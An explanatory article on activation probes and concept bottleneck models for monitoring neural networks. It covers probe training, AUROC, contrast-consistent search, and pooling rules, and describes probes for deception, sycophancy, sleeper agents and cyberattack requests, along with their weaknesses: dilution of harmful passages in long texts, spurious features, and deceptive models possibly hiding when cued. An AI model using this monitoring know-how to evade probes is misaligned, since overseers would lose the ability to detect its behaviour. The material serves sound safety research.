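# Activation probes and concept bottlenecks for monitoring neural networks

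## What activation probes and concept bottlenecks are

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. It estimates whether some property is present, for example whether a statement is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network built to first predict a set of named concepts and then work out its answer from those concepts alone. Probes are now commonly used to monitor language models. Concept bottlenecks were first developed for image classification, and most of the classic examples involve X-rays or birds.

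Both tools address the difficulty of telling how a neural network reaches its output. Nobody writes the rules a modern network follows. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and the finished weights are unlabeled. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a radiologist working with a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. She may want to know whether the grade depended on a bone spur and what it would have been without one, but an ordinary network outputs only the grade.

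### From an input to activations

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers that a layer computes for one input. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values, the last holds one score per category, and the activations are the lists in between.

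A language model computes a separate vector for each token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one in a learned table. Nearly all current language models then use an architecture called the transformer. Most work on probes now assumes the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes an update and adds it to the stream.

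The update has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as two successive additions:

- vector after attention = old vector + attention update
- new vector = vector after attention + feedforward update

The attention step copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. The feedforward step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

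Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Counting one vector per token and layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activation vectors, or about 131 million numbers. In such models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. This makes it an obvious place to attach a probe, though probes can also be attached elsewhere.

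### Why a property may correspond to a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and this geometric view explains why a tool as simple as a probe can work. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property of its input as a direction in that space, and the activation lies further along that direction when the property is more strongly present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if a single direction stood for gender.

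The example is famous but not very representative. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They write an activation containing several features as a sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Their main reason for expecting this is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction, so a later layer can use a feature stored this way in a single step. They also explain how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another,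 but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these extra directions causes interference, because a strong feature also registers faintly along other features' directions.

The individual entries of a residual stream need not mean anything on their own. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. A probe therefore weighs all the entries together instead of reading a "cyberattack number" from a fixed position.

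A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the property, so a probe may fail because they defined it in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues cite work on a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes for which squares held black pieces and which held white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer.

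There is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular property will be one of them.

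Theory does not settle whether a linear probe will work for a given property either, so it has to be tested. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of language, training on next-token prediction produces linear concepts. As Lee and colleagues point out, results of this type cover only the last layer, and probes are often placed in middle layers. The residual stream is a sum, but that does not justify a linear probe, because *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every update in the sum depends non-linearly on what came before.

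### Reading a model and constraining one

Suppose a model's activations had three entries instead of thousands, and someone wanted to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe for this property consists of three weights and a constant, say 0.8, 0.1, 1.0 and −1.0. For a request whose activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the probe computes

0.8 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0.

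The logistic function turns this score into a probability of about 0.73. A different request with the activation (0.5, 2.0, −0.3) scores −0.7, which gives a probability of about 0.33. The weight vector (0.8, 0.1, 1.0) is the probe direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Training sets the three weights and the constant term from labelled examples, without changing the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without affecting it.

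A bird classifier with a concept bottleneck has two parts. The first, the concept encoder, takes a photograph and scores named attributes, such as 0.9 for "striped chest" and 0.3 for "grey crown". The second, the label predictor, receives only those two scores, not the photograph. Suppose it multiplies "striped chest" by 3 to score *song sparrow* and "grey crown" by 2 to score *house sparrow*. Song sparrow wins by 2.7 to 0.6. If a birdwatcher sees that the stripes are the shadow of a branch and sets "striped chest" to 0, the answer changes to house sparrow. Koh and colleagues built a bird model with the same structure, using 112 attributes and 200 species. They write it as f(g(x)), where g is the concept encoder, f the label predictor and x the image.

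The probe isn't used to train the model or produce its answers, so removing it doesn't change the model's behavior. A probe that scores well therefore shows that the activation contains information about the property, but not whether the model uses it. In a concept bottleneck, the model computes its answer from the concept values alone. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from a network that outputs concepts *alongside* its answer. Overwriting "striped chest" in such a network doesn't change the species prediction, because the prediction isn't computed from that value.

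The bottleneck's guarantee covers only the concept values themselves, and a value labelled "striped chest" can still carry information about other things, a fault known as leakage. Someone must also choose the concepts before training and, in the original design, label every training image with them. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?* that the method assumes the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the model either loses accuracy or passes the missing information through the concept values. A probe needs much less preparation, because anyone with access to the activations and a set of labelled examples can fit one to a finished model, and can later fit another for a property nobody had thought of.

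A probe cannot find information that training did not put in the network in readable form. Koh and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for the bird attributes on a standard network that had learned only to name species. The probes got 9.3% of attribute values wrong, against 3.1–3.4% for the bottleneck models, and probes also did worse on the knee X-rays. The comparison favours the bottlenecks because their whole concept encoder was trained on the attribute labels, while training the probes adjusted only a final layer of weights. However, anyone who probes a finished model has the same limitation.

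### Measuring how well a classifier separates cases

Most results on probes are reported as one of three numbers. The table below uses invented data and lists ten requests to a language model in order of the score a probe gave them. Four of the requests are real attempts to get help with an attack.

| Request | Attack? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | yes | 0.97 |
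| Get me into my neighbour's router | yes | 0.91 |
| Explain how this virus spreads so I can block it | no | 0.84 |
| Make a copy of this bank's login page to fool customers | yes | 0.78 |
| Check my own website for weak passwords | no | 0.62 |
| Let me read my partner's messages in secret | yes | 0.45 |
| How does a firewall work? | no | 0.33 |
| Why does my code crash on line 12? | no | 0.21 |
| Translate this menu | no | 0.12 |
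| Suggest a name for my cat | no | 0.05 |

A monitor is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, four requests in the table raise an alarm. Three of the table's four attacks are among them, so recall, the share of true cases that raise an alarm, is 75%. (Some papers report the complement, the false negative rate, which is 25% here.) The fourth alarm is for the harmless question about blocking a virus. One of the six harmless requests therefore raises an alarm, a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches every attack but doubles the false positive rate to 33%.

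AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Four attacks and six harmless requests make 24 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 21 of them. In the other three, the fake login page scores below the virus question, and the partner's messages score below both the virus question and the website check. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875.

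That is convenient for comparing probes, but it can make them look better than they are. An operator who tolerates no false alarms would have to set the threshold above 0.84, and this probe would then miss half the attacks despite its respectable AUROC. The mistake on the virus question is also realistic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose to study cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* partly because harmful requests look so much like ordinary defensive security work.

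### Early history

Classifying through named attributes predates its use in deep networks. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures, not to make classifiers interpretable. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table relating each kind to 85 attributes. A system could learn the attributes from some animals and then identify a new one from its description. Networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than such systems, and according to Koh and colleagues, this led to a belief that readable concepts reduce performance.

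Probes came from a different question, about what the layers of those successful networks were doing. Alain and Bengio fitted separate linear classifiers at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image network, to predict each image's category. The classifier on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost continuously to 31% after the last.

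This seems odd at first, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the image cannot increase with depth. They explained that the layers change the *form* of the information, and compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person standing in front of the lion. A linear probe measures this kind of accessibility rather than the amount of information present.

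In the same paper, Alain and Bengio attached probes to a handwritten-digit network before any training, when its weights were still random, and found that the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has *learned* the property, unless there is a baseline to compare it with.

Koh and colleagues revived the attribute approach in 2020. They showed how to convert an ordinary deep network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers and training that layer to match the concepts. They presented the ability to correct the predicted concepts by hand as the main benefit. Of the papers Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

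Probes began as a way to study networks and later came to be used to monitor them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers trained probes to detect truthfulness, deception and "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes growing reliance on probes in language-model agents, where a probe can flag a malicious request before the agent acts on it.

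Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. A second language model that checks every exchange can double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues note, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed while processing the text. Their findings informed probes that now screen for cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, Google's language model. Unlike a text filter, a probe is fitted to the activations of one version of one model, so updating that model may leave the probe out of date.

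## Training a linear probe

Fitting the weights of a linear probe takes little computation. Researchers make most of the choices that determine what the probe will detect before fitting it, when they define the property and collect examples of it.

### Defining the property

Words like "truth" and "deception" can refer to several properties, and a probe may learn a different property from the one it is named after. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is true or false, not whether a model answers questions correctly. They also use only statements the model very probably understands, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that a probe's errors don't simply reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

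The definition should also settle borderline cases. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it agrees with a user's *false* claim, so a reply that agrees with a true claim is a negative example. Such replies make up 29% of their negatives. Without them, a probe could score perfectly by detecting agreement alone. Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well their probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, so including these examples may not have been enough.

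### Building and labelling examples

Ideally, each positive example has a negative partner that differs from it only in the property, because the probe will learn to use any difference that predicts the label. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio built such pairs from 306 true facts. In both members of a pair, a user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same reply, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The members differ only in the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which describes an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. The reply stops five words before the end, so it could still turn out true or false. High-stakes and low-stakes examples can't be matched this closely, because changing the stakes means changing the words.

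If the classes in the training data are poorly matched, a probe can learn an incidental difference between them instead of the intended concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they applied it to other text.

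Some properties correlate with the label because of the subject matter. For example, a true statement about which country a city is in usually ends with the most likely word. Across Marks and Tegmark's statements of this kind, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that a language model assigned to the text. They therefore added negated statements, such as that Paris is not in France, where the likely ending makes the statement false. The correlation for these was −0.63. Tracking likelihood helps a probe much less when it is trained on both sets.

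Researchers who construct their own pairs already know the labels. Otherwise, people or another language model must assign them, and even established datasets contain many errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. Some of those votes may be wrong, as native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of labels in an earlier check. But most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical and that a probe classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical, so reading the cases where probe and label disagree is a quick way to find mistakes.

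Synthetic examples are easy to match, and they can cover events that almost never occur in ordinary use. Real examples show what a monitor will encounter, including harmless requests that could set off false alarms. To train their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues combined harmless traffic from a Google product, attacks and innocent look-alikes that security experts had selected and labelled, and synthetic conversations that become malicious over several turns.

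A probe trained only on synthetic data may perform worse on real data. Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probes on single messages written by GPT-4o. One of the best had an AUROC of 0.993 on new messages of this kind but 0.774 on real conversations. The real conversations also had several turns, so the drop isn't due only to the change from synthetic to real text.

Researchers must also decide whether the model should write the probe's training text or only read it. A model computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens in both cases, so the choice only affects which texts the probe learns from. A monitor for users' requests should learn from text the model reads. If the probe is meant to detect something the model itself does, such as making up an answer, handwritten examples may contain sentences the model would never produce, and the probe could learn to detect how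 unusual they are instead.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, avoided this by sampling five answers to each question from the same version of GPT-4o that they probed. They kept only questions where all five answers were right or all five were wrong, which removes most lucky guesses. But the two classes no longer share questions, so a probe could do well partly by recognising hard questions.

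### Recording activations and choosing where to probe

The next step is to run every example through the frozen model and save the activations. Some tokens have to be left out. In the deception pairs, the system prompt states the label, so Bajwa and Poesio kept only the activations for the assistant's reply. The reply has the same words in both members of a pair, but its activations can still differ because attention copies information forward from the system prompt. They also dropped the formatting markers around each chat message, which are identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training examples.

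A probe that uses a single token usually takes the last one. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop that ends each statement. When they tried the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

The best layer depends on the property. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers using cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after fitting it on the other four. They kept both members of each pair in the same part. The earliest layer with the highest AUROC was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth becomes linearly readable in later layers for compound statements than for simple ones.

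The best layer varies between models. Tillman and Mossing's probes on GPT-4o worked best about 75% of the way through the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a depth of about 44% in advance for three smaller models. When they later tested ten depths, the best layer beat their choice by no more than 0.004 AUROC on average. The exact layer often matters little, and in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Researchers should still choose the layer without looking at the test data, because picking the one with the best test score overstates the probe's performance.

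### Three ways to compute the direction

Write h for an activation, w for the probe's weights, b for its constant, and y for the label, which is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. *Logistic regression* turns the score w·h + b into a probability p with the logistic function, and finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) ∑ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the n training examples and grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

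The penalty matters because activations have so many entries. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 600 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the probe has learned anything. Without a penalty, the weights would also grow without limit, because larger weights always push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

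No value of λ suits every model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of an activation entry within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and at least 4,000 in a Gemma model. Bajwa and Poesio therefore rescaled each entry to mean zero and variance one before fitting the probe with λ = 10.

*Difference of means* needs no optimisation. If μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ that of the negative ones, the direction is

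w = μ₁ − μ₀.

It ignores how the examples spread around their averages. *Linear discriminant analysis*, or LDA, corrects for that spread:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where S is the covariance matrix within the classes, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together. For both methods, when the classes are equally large, the boundary goes halfway between the two average scores.

An example with two entries shows what the correction does. Let the positive class have mean (1, 0) and the negative class (−1, 0). Within each class, both entries follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so

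S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The difference of means is (2, 0), so this probe uses only the first entry and classifies by its sign. That entry has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The probe is wrong when noise moves the entry more than one standard deviation toward the other class, so it classifies about 84% of cases correctly.

For LDA, the inverse of S is (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), and the score becomes

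first entry − 0.8 × second entry.

The average scores are still +1 and −1, but the variance has shrunk to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. Each average now lies 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

The second entry is useless on its own, since it averages zero in both classes. However, its noise is positively correlated with the noise in the first entry, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. For example, suppose noise lowers both entries of a positive example by 1.5, to (−0.5, −1.5). The first entry alone would misclassify it, but the corrected score, −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, gives the correct class.

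This advantage depends on the correlation. If the correlation disappeared once the probe was in use, the corrected score would have a standard deviation of about 1.28 and its accuracy would fall to 78%, while the difference of means would stay at 84%. Marks and Tegmark accordingly use the covariance correction for data from the same distribution as the training set and the plain difference of means for other data.

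When the classes are bell-shaped with a shared covariance, as here, no score separates them better than LDA. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression approaches the same direction given unlimited data. Real datasets are limited, and a covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has more than eight million distinct values to estimate. The matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activation entries. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal. A small λ keeps most of the covariance correction, but as λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

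### Validating the probe

A probe must be validated on examples that weren't used to fit it, and related examples must stay on the same side of the split. Tillman and Mossing had several answers to some questions, so they kept all the answers to a question in either the training set or the test set. Kramár and colleagues took their harmless validation and test traffic from a different Google product than their training traffic, using only non-coding requests for validation and only coding requests for testing. Passing such a test shows that a probe works beyond the source it was trained on.

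Bajwa and Poesio compared difference of means and logistic regression under the same conditions. With each method, they turned token activations into one score by using only the last token or by averaging over tokens. With logistic regression, they also tried an average with learned weights ("attention"). The table gives each probe's AUROC on four datasets that differ from its training data. The honest and deceptive answers use identical words in AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, but differ in Roleplaying. The high-stakes test uses real conversations. The sycophancy probes were tested on arithmetic claims after being trained on other subjects.

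| Probe | Deception: AI Liar | Deception: Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

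No combination did best on every dataset. Probes that used every token did best on high-stakes conversations, where the evidence can be spread over the whole exchange. For sycophancy, the last token worked better because the replies share a template and differ mainly in their final word. With averaging, logistic regression beat difference of means on three of the four datasets.

With the last token alone, logistic regression never beat difference of means by this measure, although it scored higher on the original kind of data for both deception (0.996 against 0.948) and high stakes (0.968 against 0.885). This would be expected if logistic regression had relied on correlations specific to the training set, as LDA does in the two-entry example, but the study didn't test that explanation.

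The AUROC figures also don't show how poorly a probe can perform at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the averaged logistic regression probe caught 86% of high-stakes cases in the synthetic test data but only 5% in the real conversations. The results come from one fairly small model, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using difference of means, which slightly favours that method. They also tested the directions for steering, and the ranking of the methods again depended on the behaviour.

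### Training without labels

People can't label examples of a property they can't judge, such as whether a claim at the limits of human knowledge is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for such cases in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS starts from yes-no questions and answers each one both ways, so that "Are cats mammals?" yields one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The software records an activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe doesn't simply learn which word comes last. Finally, it fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the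 average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second makes one of them small, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 for both gives 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

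CCS reached 71.2% accuracy on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues made prompts misleading by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

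These results suggested that CCS had found what the models "know". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that a low loss does not support this conclusion. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. This is because the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

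Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and recorded activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

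In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character named Alice's opinion of the review, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who wants a lie detector, because real texts are full of opinions, and a model may represent what someone believes more prominently than what is true.

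CCS's loss may also contribute less than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the original results in which principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation, was about 97–98% as effective on the same pairs. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent need not be knowledge. Labels would have ruled out "Banana" and "Shed", because random words don't predict the labels, but supervised probes still need well-matched examples to rule out other features that match the labels throughout the training set.

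### Sparse autoencoders and task prompts

Ordinary probes use the activation as it is. One proposed improvement is to pass it first through a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe limited to recognisable features might need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

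Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets. For each one, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the classes and fitted logistic regression to them. Adding this method to five ordinary ones and picking the best on validation data gave no gain on average when training sets were small or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, sparse-autoencoder probes also failed to beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data had shifted. One reason is that a feature can fail on shifted data. The living-room feature detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

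The result also depends on how strong the ordinary probe is. With the last token only, sparse-autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value across all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the ordinary probes access to all tokens through attention.

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion on GPT-4o, where autoencoder features pooled over all tokens generally beat raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and made-up answers. Their main comparison used raw activations from the last token only, so part of the gain may have come from using more of the text. The method also took a lot of compute, as they pre-trained the autoencoder on 136 billion tokens.

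Tillman and Mossing had more success with *prompted probing*. They add a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, then run the model on the result and probe the last token. They argue that the question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes by the widest margin when labelled examples were scarce. In four tests that changed the language or conversation format, prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary probes, whereas sparse-autoencoder probes did worse in two.

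The extra question removes much of a probe's computational advantage, because the monitored model must process the text again. For similar compute, an operator could ask the model the question directly and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No", which requires no labelled data. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline that probes beat only with enough training examples. They also warn that the question might prompt a deceptive model to hide something, whereas an ordinary probe gives no such cue. For moderation, they report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

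## Scoring a long text from its tokens

A linear probe can score every token, but a monitor needs a single score to determine whether the whole text should raise an alarm. A pooling rule combines the token scores into that number. The choice of rule shifts the results somewhat for a text of a few sentences, as in Bajwa and Poesio's comparison of last-token and averaged probes, but it can determine whether the probe detects anything in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens.

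### Last token and mean

The simplest rule is to score only the last token, which can work very well on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules for a difference-of-means probe on 20 domains, with no text longer than 512 tokens. The last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the highest-scoring token and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. In a much longer prompt, a harmful request may be far from the end, and the last token's activation reflects it only if the model's attention copied the relevant information forward to that token.

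Mean pooling uses every token. If sₜ is the probe's score for token t and the text has n tokens, the text's score is

(1/n) ∑ sₜ.

With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. Training therefore needs only one vector per text.

The weakness of the mean is dilution. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and every token scores −1 except for a harmful passage of 10 tokens that score 6. The mean is

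(10 × 6 + 990 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.93.

A monitor with its threshold at 0 would not flag this text. A threshold of −0.95 would flag it, but harmless texts also differ in their averages, and those differences could easily be larger than the gap of 0.07. If the same passage is in a text of 100,000 tokens, the gap shrinks to 0.0007.

### Rules that look for a passage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, ran into this problem at Anthropic while detecting prompts that sought information about biological weapons. Their solution was to train a mean probe as before but score new texts with an *exponential moving average*:

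eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁, with e₀ = 0 and α = 0.5.

The text's score is the highest value that eₜ reaches. In the example, the running average is about −1 before the harmful passage, 2.5 after its first token, 4.25 after its second and 5.99 after its tenth. (Cunningham and colleagues convert each token's score to a probability before averaging, whereas Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, as here.)

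The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the moving average, the probe performed between a classifier that needed about 2% and one that needed about 9%.

*Attention pooling* learns which tokens should count most. It uses two learned vectors, q and v, and gives a text with activations hₜ the score

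∑ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / ∑ exp(q·hₜ).

Here v·hₜ is the token's score and exp(q·hₜ) is its weight. EleutherAI's *attention probes* use several of these score-and-weight pairs, called heads, so that different heads can respond to different kinds of evidence.

Attention delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If q·hₜ is 3 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the others, each harmful token weighs about 20 times as much as each of the others, and the ten together have 17% of the total weight. The text scores 0.18, just above the threshold. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same passage has only 0.2% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.99.

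A monitor can compute this average as the text arrives, without storing earlier activations. Kramár and colleagues derive the update

new average = old average + β × (new token's score − old average),

where β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. Each head has to keep only two numbers, the average and the logarithm of the total weight.

Dilution disappears if the rule takes a maximum instead of an average over the whole text. Kramár and colleagues call one such rule *MultiMax*. It adds up the highest token score from each head:

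∑ₖ maxₜ (vₖ·yₜ).

The sum is over the heads k, and yₜ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activation of token t. Their attention probes use the same kind of network, with two layers of width 100, so neither probe is linear. Each head can select a different token, and adding harmless text cannot lower the score.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) introduced a compromise, the *maximum of rolling means*, to activation probing in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. It averages the scores in every window of m consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

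maxₜ (1/m)(sₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + sₜ).

With m = 10, the best window in the example scores 6. Kramár and colleagues also used 10-token windows but replaced the plain average in each with an attention-weighted one. The weights are normalized separately within each window, so the rest of the text cannot dilute its score.

The table applies each rule, with a single head, to the 1,000-token example and two variations. The last column replaces the harmful passage with one stray token that scores 6, such as an alarming word in a harmless sentence.

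| Pooling rule | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.93 | −0.999 | −0.99 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.5 |
| Attention | 0.18 | −0.99 | −0.86 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

### False alarms from taking a maximum

A maximum gives harmless text more chances to score high as the text gets longer. If each of N independent windows has a probability p of crossing the threshold by accident, the probability of a false alarm is

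1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose p is one in 100,000. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens contains 100 separate ten-token windows, so it has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 windows, so its chance is 59%. The formula is only a rough guide, because windows in real text overlap and resemble their neighbours, but a threshold that works for short texts can still be far too low for long ones.

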